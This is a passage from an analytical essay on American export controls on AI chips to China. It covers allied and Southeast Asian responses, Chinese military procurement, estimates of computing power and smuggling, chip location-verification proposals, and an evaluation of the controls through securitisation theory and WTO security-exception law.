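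The events of 2026 fit a spiral even less well. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted purchases. That could still fit a spiral if Chinese officials saw the offer as a trap, and Lutnick had talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. After the November rule on rented computing, analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* warned of retaliation that could damage the trade truce. Eight days later, China instead extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium to American buyers.

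China's efforts to make its own chips also began long before October 2022. Yıldız traces them through a 2006 science plan, a 2009 project to reduce imports of chipmaking technology, and a state investment fund set up in 2014. A 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of meeting 40 per cent of the country's chip needs by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The fund's three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, were worth about $22 billion, $30 billion and $47.5 billion. The first two rounds, which made up more than half of the total, came before the controls on AI chips, and the largest came after.

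However, starting the count in 2022 is somewhat unfair to China. In 1952, as Qiao-Franco and colleagues recount, the Western allies banned the sale to China of hundreds of goods that the Soviet bloc could still buy. American restrictions on military and dual-use goods continued after the Cold War, so Chinese planners in 2006 had good reason to expect more.

The American controls most likely strengthened an existing policy by giving Chinese companies a commercial reason to follow it. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company that bought Huawei's AI chips accepted a worse product to serve a government goal. Afterwards, it was also protecting itself against the next American rule. The day after the November 2026 announcement, shares in SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, rose 7 per cent while Alibaba's fell 5 per cent, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center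 boom, shares slump* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently expected the limits on rented computing to send business to Chinese factories.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States could not keep chipmaking machines from China on its own, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits and Japanese companies make many of the others. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment from July, and the Dutch ones covered some of ASML's older but still advanced machines from September. China announced its export licence requirements for gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch published their rule, so it was probably targeting the United States' partners as well as the United States.

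These matching rules are fairly strong evidence that both governments accepted that the machines could help a foreign army. The Dutch government said it wanted to prevent military uses, avoid unwanted dependence on other countries and keep its own technological lead. But neither government named China as the target, and both had another reason to act. BIS exempts some countries with similar controls from its rules on foreign-made machines, so an ally that restricts exports itself can keep control of those decisions. It is less clear that the two governments shared Sullivan's aim of the largest possible American lead.

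In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared that Europe would lose the company's production and know-how. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. Qiao-Franco and colleagues think poor diplomatic preparation and follow-up made the dispute worse.

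### Singapore and Malaysia

The day after BIS announced its rule on rented computing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. But he promised to act against companies that used Singapore to evade them and offered to help American officials inspect data centres, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He cited the rule of law and Singapore's reputation as a trusted place to do business, rather than a danger from Chinese AI.

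Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help its own inquiry into false declarations over servers, despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. On Manus, Singapore said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected each country's security concerns, according to a headline listed with Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

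Malaysia has more to lose from the American rule. People in the industry estimate that about half of its data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, in a local bank's worst case, Malaysia would lose only 0.19 percentage points of economic growth in 2027.

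On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said there was no credible evidence or foreign request that would justify investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary. Two weeks later BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, and Malaysia then told data centres not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had said that Malaysia, as "a trading nation", wanted companies to follow the rules.

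Both governments were complying without accepting the claim that Chinese computing is a threat. They need American chips, and Washington can cut off the supply. Such compliance has limits, because BIS depends on local officials for much of what it learns about a data centre's tenants. Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose their final users. A government that believed Chinese computing threatened it would have a reason to change that law, whereas one that mainly wants to keep its chip supply may do only what Washington asks.

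### Countries that lost access to American models

The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's newest models persuaded many Europeans that depending on American AI was a threat. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) points out that the order cut off Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada along with everyone else, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with the United States. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that European leaders called for frontier models of their own. One Finnish member of the European Parliament, quoted in 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, said that Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Xi had made much the same argument about foreign technology ten years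 earlier.

Europe's plans for technological sovereignty, like China's chip plans, predated the shock. The European Commission had presented proposals a week before the order, and quarrels with Trump over Greenland and trade had already won support for such plans. The order gave supporters a real example of a danger that had previously been hypothetical.

European governments kept working with the United States, however. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commission was also seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, while insisting that it would not negotiate over European law. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said trusted partners should help set common standards instead of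 having controls imposed on them.

An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Building around American technology is easier for models than for chips. A country with its own model no longer has to worry about an order like the one in June, but it still depends on Washington for future chip shipments if it trains and runs that model on Nvidia processors.

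## Do the chip controls reduce the danger they name?

American officials restricted AI chips in 2022 because they feared what China's armed forces would do with them. The controls reduce that danger only if the armed forces benefit from such chips, the controls leave China with less computing power, and having less slows the development of dangerous abilities. People on both sides of the debate often prove one of these claims and assume the others. For example, a smuggled server shows that enforcement failed once, but not that smuggling has made up for the chips China can't buy.

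### What the Chinese military asks for

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, so outsiders can read some of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 that sought AI to help with command, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) uses the same kind of evidence to trace how American chips help the PLA.

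Some PLA units ask for the chips themselves. In May 2025 a military laboratory wanted 16 Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Other units ask for AI models from Chinese companies. One wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths, and another wanted one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so the PLA can benefit from those chips without owning any.

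*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate intelligence company WireScreen, is the largest count of military purchases. It covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular AI processor. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The buyers include cyber units and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. WireScreen found that the controls caused failed tenders and shortages but did not stop the military from acquiring the chips.

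Chinese buyers could legally import the A100 until 2022 and the slower A800 until late 2023, so a record that names either chip isn't necessarily evidence of smuggling. BusinessWorld notes that Nvidia chips in military use may predate the controls. A request for chips also doesn't prove that they were delivered. On the other hand, an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, so the public records could leave out the most important purchases.

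Nobody has published a figure for how much of China's military AI depends on top-end chips, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't show the scale of use. Many of those documents require domestic technology. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes one military contractor that builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Weapons already in service have even less need for top-end chips. A Chinese military analyst quoted in SCMP's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* said in 2023 that they ran mostly on chips made with 28- or 45-nanometre processes, which are far older than the A100's. He had an obvious reason to play down the controls, but missiles and radars do commonly use old, reliable chips.

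Most known requests for top-end chips are small, as Nvidia pointed out in its reply to WireScreen's findings, according to Tom's Hardware, but small orders can still meet a buyer's needs. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the whole model. Export controls are unlikely to keep so few chips out of a country of China's size. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of large mixed orders.

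Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and commercial laboratories do most of this work in China. The controls are therefore more likely to affect the PLA by slowing those laboratories than by denying it chips directly. So the military case for the controls depends heavily on how much computing power China's civilian companies have and what they could do with more.

### How much less computing China has

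Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip that is half as fast counts as 0.5. This leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, and probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than about 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations expects this figure to fall to 2 per cent in 2027 as Nvidia grows.

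Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch AI thinks that about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and that 430,000 others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei's newest chip also has smaller processors than the previous one, probably because China's factories make fewer defective ones at that size. The memory shortage and the manufacturing defects suggest that the controls on memory and chipmaking machines have limited Huawei at least as much as the better-known controls on finished chips have limited its customers.

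Satellite pictures provide a check on these figures. Researchers measured the cooling equipment at a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its chips could use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI compared Horinger with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and found that Horinger had 7 per cent as much computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, so a lack of power doesn't explain the difference. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have about 40 per cent of its computing capacity.

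Estimates of China's total AI computing power vary widely. The Institute for Progress puts it at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About a million of the current total is computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million.

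| What is counted | H100-equivalents | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Computing available to China, including rented chips | 4.6 million | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| China's total computing | 2.5 to 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Horinger data centre | 81,000 | Epoch AI |

People who think the controls have failed often point to China's growing self-sufficiency. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, includes a forecast that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch's figures, because Huawei can win half of a market that is short of chips and still make very few by American standards.

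### What smuggling adds

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate doesn't include rented chips that stay abroad.

Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways. They counted chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing from legitimate trade, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is only moderately reassuring because both methods rely on guesses. The researchers didn't know, for instance, whether investigators detect 10 per cent of diverted chips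 or 80 per cent.

One case accounts for about half of the chips on Epoch's list. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (Gerut, 2026). Super Micro said it was cooperating with the authorities. The charges are allegations, and the indictment identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion had arrived.

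If the middle estimate is right, smugglers supplied three times as much computing as all the H20s Nvidia legally sold to China before April 2025. That is a serious failure of enforcement. But 660,000 is less than 3 per cent of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone, so smuggling has reduced China's shortage without ending it.

American controls are one reason for China's shortage of computing, but Beijing also limited supply for part of 2026 by holding back imports of H200 chips that Washington had licensed.

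### Does less computing mean weaker models?

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training AI as China, but the best American models are only about six and a half months ahead. In the institute's account, described in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of months to the lead, distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their training computing would.

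By some measures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. On Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The 2.7 per cent difference between these scores means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That lead mostly reflects how well the models answer ordinary questions.

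Arena ratings are a poor measure of the abilities that worry governments. American and British testers found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the latest American models. Moonshot has faced accusations that it trained partly on restricted chips in third countries and used distillation. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, Kimi K3's performance is partly a result of evasion and overstates what Chinese laboratories can do under the controls.

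Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. The best example is DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word it processes, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. DeepSeek also programmed part of each Nvidia H800 chip to manage data traffic between chips, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the 2022 rule. This programming was clearly a response to the controls, but the first technique wasn't, since laboratories elsewhere were already using versions of it.

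Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency doesn't cancel an advantage in computing. If a new method doubles what every laboratory gets from each chip, a laboratory with 16 times as many chips as its rival still has 16 times the effective computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

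Jensen Huang argued that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting many more of them, since its energy is cheap. He said China made 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk answers that such a figure includes chips for cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI, and that China makes only about a million chips a year that are useful for that purpose. That supply limits China's ability to make up for weaker chips by connecting ten times as many.

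The supporters have the stronger argument, but their success so far is modest. A delay of six and a half months is short compared with the years that armed forces usually take to adopt a new weapon. It matters more for cyberattacks, where the conversion time, in Grinberg's terms, is very short because an intelligence service could use a new model within days. After the delay, China has a model as good as the one that caused the alarm.

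A chip shortage may limit how widely China can use AI more than it limits the quality of its best model. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and running more copies at once takes more chips. If one country can run ten million AI programmers and another only a million of the same quality, the first has a large advantage that no test of a single model would detect. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of computing power leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas. Comparisons of the best models therefore probably understate the effect of the controls.

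### What the controls cost American firms

Crosignani and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024, studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. When the controls were announced, the average supplier's share return was about 2.5 percentage points lower than the wider market's movement would predict. The losses added up to roughly $130 billion of market value. Affected companies later had lower profits and fewer employees, and received less bank lending. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover.

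CSIS researchers instead asked whether the controls had harmed innovation at chip companies, and found that they hadn't. Both results can be true. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can fall within days of an announcement, but a company that loses those profits may still protect its research budget by paying shareholders less. The New York study also covers many kinds of technology, so its $130 billion is not the cost of the AI chip rules.

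Demand for AI chips surged when ChatGPT appeared, just after the October 2022 rule, and gave chip companies a strong reason to spend more on research regardless of their sales to China. That increase could hide harm from the controls, which weakens any finding that they did not hurt innovation. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that saw the same rise in demand but had no Chinese customers to lose. Such companies are hard to find because few resemble Nvidia.

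In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia's sales of H20 chips fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data-centre processors was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. American firms have so far absorbed the lost sales easily, but that could change if demand elsewhere weakens or Huawei begins to win their foreign customers.

### Why enforcement is hard

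An exporter can check a buyer before a sale, but the chips can then be resold many times. Nvidia sells some chips directly and many more through server makers, a few large distributors and a scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for a later diversion unless they knew the buyer planned it. The law also forbids them to deliberately avoid finding out, but this is difficult to prove. Foreign resellers are liable under American law too, though investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

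BIS can also send inspectors, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors can still be fooled, however. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with copied serial-number labels, and that one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm. BIS is also short of staff and uses outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

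Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies a more basic weakness. The controls depend on officials knowing where a chip is and who is using it after the sale, but the rules provide no technical means of finding out. In the cases that reached court, investigators pieced together the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

A location check would show the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur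 but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it has moved, because ordinary internet traffic also causes delays. The checker has to allow for these delays, which lets a smuggler move a chip some distance undetected. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a radio into the chip package to make the timing steadier. In its simulations, honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, so a relay could hide about 260 kilometres. Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. A much cruder check could tell Malaysia from China, but it would be less useful in places close to the Chinese border.

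The Chip Security Act would require sellers to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location before export, and to report chips that had been diverted. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when American Action Forum listed it among bills on China's access to computing. Avellar and Grunewald think that BIS could introduce location checks based on timing in about a year, at fairly low cost. One supporter quoted by The Cipher Brief says that verification could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if Washington had the political will.

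Location checks would probably achieve less than hoped. A check can't recover a chip that is already in China, though it could stop the next shipment to the same buyer. It works only after someone has switched the chip on, so chips diverted from a warehouse would go unnoticed until they failed to report. It also can't identify who is using a rented chip that stays in its permitted location. A law requiring the checks could also harm relations with China and would give Chinese officials a better reason to avoid American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door. If China did avoid American chips, that would suit those in Washington who want no sales to China and hinder those who want China to stay dependent on them.

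### What would China have built without the controls?

The controls have been in place since 2022, and every estimate of their success depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Researchers can count the chips that China has, but they have to guess how many it would otherwise have bought, how many Huawei would have made, and how good China's models would have become.

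Spending gives a rough idea of how much of the American lead in computing comes from the controls. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against about $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts, according to Heffernan. That is a ratio of about 7.5 to 1, so even if Chinese companies had been able to buy the same chips at the same prices, they would still have had much less computing. The American advantage in training computing is 16 to 1, about twice the advantage in spending. On this comparison, the controls roughly doubled the gap, and the difference in spending accounts for the rest.

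That calculation could easily be wrong in either direction. Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought Blackwell chips, in which case the controls explain more of the gap. Their spending also covers more than training. The comparison is mainly a reason not to credit the controls with the whole difference between the two countries.

It is also hard to tell how much the controls contributed to Huawei's progress. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) stresses that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. But the controls also gave Huawei customers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against confident claims about what would have happened without them and compares chips with solar panels and electric cars. Western governments didn't keep those technologies from China,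 and Chinese companies came to dominate both industries. Free trade therefore doesn't reliably keep China dependent, though the comparison can't prove that controls would have done better.

In the short run, the controls have almost certainly left China with less computing in 2026 than it would have had, because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace those that Chinese companies can't buy. That could change over ten years if protection from Nvidia's competition helps Huawei build an industry it would otherwise have lacked. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) similarly found a clear American lead in several areas but no certainty that it would last.

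### Real threats and constructed ones

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by military power and the fear it causes, complain that securitisation theory does not address evidence of this kind. An army with better targeting software is more dangerous whether or not a minister calls it a threat. Balzacq made a related criticism from within the field in 2005, arguing that some threats do damage however they are described.

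Defenders of the theory can answer that a claim may be both constructed and true. Calling a threat constructed means that people had to select certain facts, decide what was in danger, and persuade others to act. The facts they selected may be real. The PLA did ask for H100s, and it does want AI for targeting. But officials could have accepted all the evidence about the PLA and still chosen responses other than controlling chips at a TPP of 4,800 or aiming for the largest possible lead.

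This answer works as long as scholars don't use "constructed" to mean "invented". It also shows which parts of the American case can be settled with evidence. Researchers can test whether the PLA uses the chips, and they can measure how much computing power China has lost and how far its models have fallen behind. But they can't test whether a six-month lead is enough, because that depends on what the lead is for.

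Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up. Qian thinks the lead people want depends more on fear than on test results, and that they support the fear with often exaggerated claims about Chinese talent, data and electricity. The fear may still be reasonable, since a six-month lead is small. But officials who want as large a lead as possible have no way to measure whether they have reached their goal, so even very good evidence that the controls work would not help them decide when to stop tightening.

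## When is it right to treat exchange with a rival as a threat?

An effective control can still be wrong if it does too much harm or guards against too small a danger. Scholars of securitisation disagree about how to judge this. Ole Wæver prefers to keep issues out of the security category and leaves exceptions to judgement, whereas Rita Floyd lists conditions that a securitisation has to meet.

### Wæver's case for less security

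Wæver summed up his position in 1995 as "less security, more politics!" He was thinking of Eastern Europe, where communist governments had treated contact with the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them an excuse to suppress it. Western supporters of détente tried to reassure those governments, hoping to make room for ordinary politics. Wæver concluded that security and insecurity are not opposites, because in both conditions people see a threat and organise their lives around it. The difference is whether they have a response to it. He would rather they stopped seeing the issue in terms of threats.

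He found more reasons in the debate over whether to call pollution a security problem. Calling something a security problem tends to put central government agencies in charge of it, even when they are badly suited to solving it. It also encourages people to divide the world into "us" and "them" and favours defending whatever exists, whether or not it deserves protection. Barry Buzan, his Copenhagen colleague, thought it might be better to make producers and tax officials count environmental costs than to give the state emergency powers.

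All these warnings apply to AI. Licensing officers now make decisions that buyers and professors used to make, scientists of Chinese descent feel under suspicion, and much of what officials defend is a lead they already have. But Wæver also observed that pollution is mostly unintentional, while security has traditionally concerned one state imposing its will on another. A rival's army acts with intent, so his argument against treating issues as security matters is weaker for chips than for the environment.

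His preference isn't absolute either. Hansen quotes him as accepting that responsibility will sometimes require securitisation "in order to block the worst". He rejects universal rules for when this applies, because he thinks each situation is unique and whoever makes the choice must answer for it. This view of responsibility is attractive, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether a minister chose badly.

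### Floyd's conditions, applied to chips and research

Floyd offers a standard adapted from the just war tradition, which sets out when a state may go to war, how it may fight and how it should stop. She summarises her theory in *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on her 2019 book. There she addresses measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. Keeping the founders of Manus in China without charge fits that description, but refusing to sell processors arguably doesn't, so a chip ban may need less justification than she requires. Her conditions are still a useful test, because a ban that met them would be hard to object to.

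Two possible policies are a ban on selling top-end AI chips to China and a ban on all joint basic research between American and Chinese universities. The first is close to American policy on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nobody has enacted the second, though the proposed SAFE Research Act would go some way towards it.

Floyd first requires a real threat, probable enough to take seriously, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people. Supporters of the chip ban can point to the Chinese army's requests for H100s and to China's growing nuclear arsenal, but better targeting software in Chinese hands doesn't by itself threaten the existence of the United States. The case is stronger if the threat is to Taiwan, because its democracy would be unlikely to survive a Chinese conquest and Floyd lets outsiders defend a threatened order.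 That case depends on how much AI would improve China's chances in a war, which nobody knows. Rataj, in a student thesis at Central European University, argues that such uncertainty is a general flaw in the theory, because governments know so little for certain about a rival's capabilities and intentions. The objection is fair, but Wæver's minister would face the same uncertainty.

The research ban fails this condition. Very little basic research could threaten a state's survival, and the exceptions, such as some work on dangerous pathogens, would justify restricting only those subjects. For Floyd, the ban is therefore unjustified, since a policy without a just cause can't satisfy the other conditions either. Those conditions are still worth applying, because a narrower ban might pass the first condition and fail a later one.

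The thing protected must also deserve protection, meaning it meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders. A technological lead is not on Floyd's list of what can qualify, so it counts only as a means of protecting something else. In a footnote, she adds that only democratic states qualify, because only they protect people's autonomy. China's leaders therefore could not justify an export control as a way to protect the Communist Party's rule, but they could appeal to the safety of Chinese people, because in her theory human beings always qualify.

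Floyd's third condition is that officials sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting. The Trump administration weakened its claim to sincerity by bargaining over the H20 and charging for the H200, though its refusal to allow sales of the B30A supports that claim. Supporters of a research ban would probably meet the condition, because they have little to gain commercially from a ban.

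The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the named threat. A minister can't count the profits of American AI companies as a benefit, but must count the harm to a Chinese hospital that never dealt with the army. The chip ban could still easily pass this test. If a war would kill a million people, a control that lowered its probability by one in ten thousand would save a hundred lives on average. The same reasoning could justify almost any measure against a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to require that the threat be probable. The research ban does badly on this test because American laboratories would lose students and ideas while Chinese scientists kept reading the published papers.

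The policy must also have a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than less harmful alternatives. The chip controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but it is disputed whether a lead of about half a year averts the danger, and whether location checks or sales of older chips would work nearly as well. For research, the 1985 policy of classifying only the dangerous projects is a less harmful alternative.

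A government that meets all five conditions may securitise but is not obliged to. Floyd argues in *When is securitization morally required* that securitising becomes a duty only as a last resort.

She also requires officials carrying out the policy to address only the threat that justified it, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. BIS's exemption for most chips not meant for data centres fits these conditions well, but the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have put on Portugal, a NATO ally, does not. A research ban based on institution would treat everyone alike on paper, but scientists of Chinese descent would probably suffer most, as they have since 2016.

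Finally, officials must end the measures once the threat has gone, or immediately if the measures were unjust from the start. Ideally they should announce this publicly, and they should try to repair the damage so that the hostility doesn't return. The chip controls do worst on this point because they have no expiry date and no stated condition for lifting them. A control tied to a particular military capability could have such a condition.

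Loader, a criminologist who contributed to the symposium, doubts that officials would ever use Floyd's list of conditions. He says they often deny that they are securitising anything and claim that an emergency leaves no time for ethical reflection. The objection about time is weak for chips, because BIS has been revising its rules for four years. Loader's more serious complaint is that Floyd neglects ordinary politics, which might deal with many dangers before anyone calls for emergency powers. He also quotes her admission that perhaps no real securitisation has ever met all her conditions.

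### What the contest does to institutions at home

Floyd also requires that a measure do less harm to what it protects than abandoning the measure would. Officials defending a democracy therefore have to count any damage the measure does to democratic institutions.

Most writers explain the technology contest in terms of threats and power. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) look instead at each side's laws and its government's relations with business. They expect the United States to keep relying more on export controls, which the executive can impose, than on large-scale industrial policy, and China to keep relying on state-led investment. The European Union wants a common strategy, but they expect it to depend largely on separate measures by its members.

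These institutions also restrain governments. Bradford and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because they argue that commercial and political pressure at home slows escalation. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule after Nvidia and other companies objected supports their argument. But this pressure is most effective when it comes from people with money and access. Nvidia's chief executive could discuss chip sales with the president, while a doctoral student who is afraid to write a paper with a former classmate has no comparable influence. Universities have lobbyists, but they also depend on the government for research money.

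The article also considers whether the contest will change the institutions themselves. There are already signs of this in the United States, where the Commerce Department cut off two AI models with a private letter to one company and the White House negotiated a share of Nvidia's revenue. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. The change in China is probably smaller, because officials there could already summon executives and give them unwritten orders. The contest may therefore do more to make American practice resemble Chinese practice than the reverse, even though the American policy is meant to protect a democracy.

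### Who decides what counts as security?

An international court could provide an outside check. The security exception in trade law, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as reproduced in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments disagree about whether the words "which it considers" let them decide only whether an action is necessary, or also whether it falls into one of these categories.

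In April 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled for the first time on a country's claim that national security justified its trade restrictions. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail traffic from Ukraine crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia said that it alone could judge its security. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

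The panel disagreed and set out a test. First, the panel decides as a question of fact whether an emergency exists. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, but an ordinary political or economic quarrel is not enough. The government must then identify its essential security interests in good faith. It decides whether the measure is necessary, as long as the measure is a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection to it.

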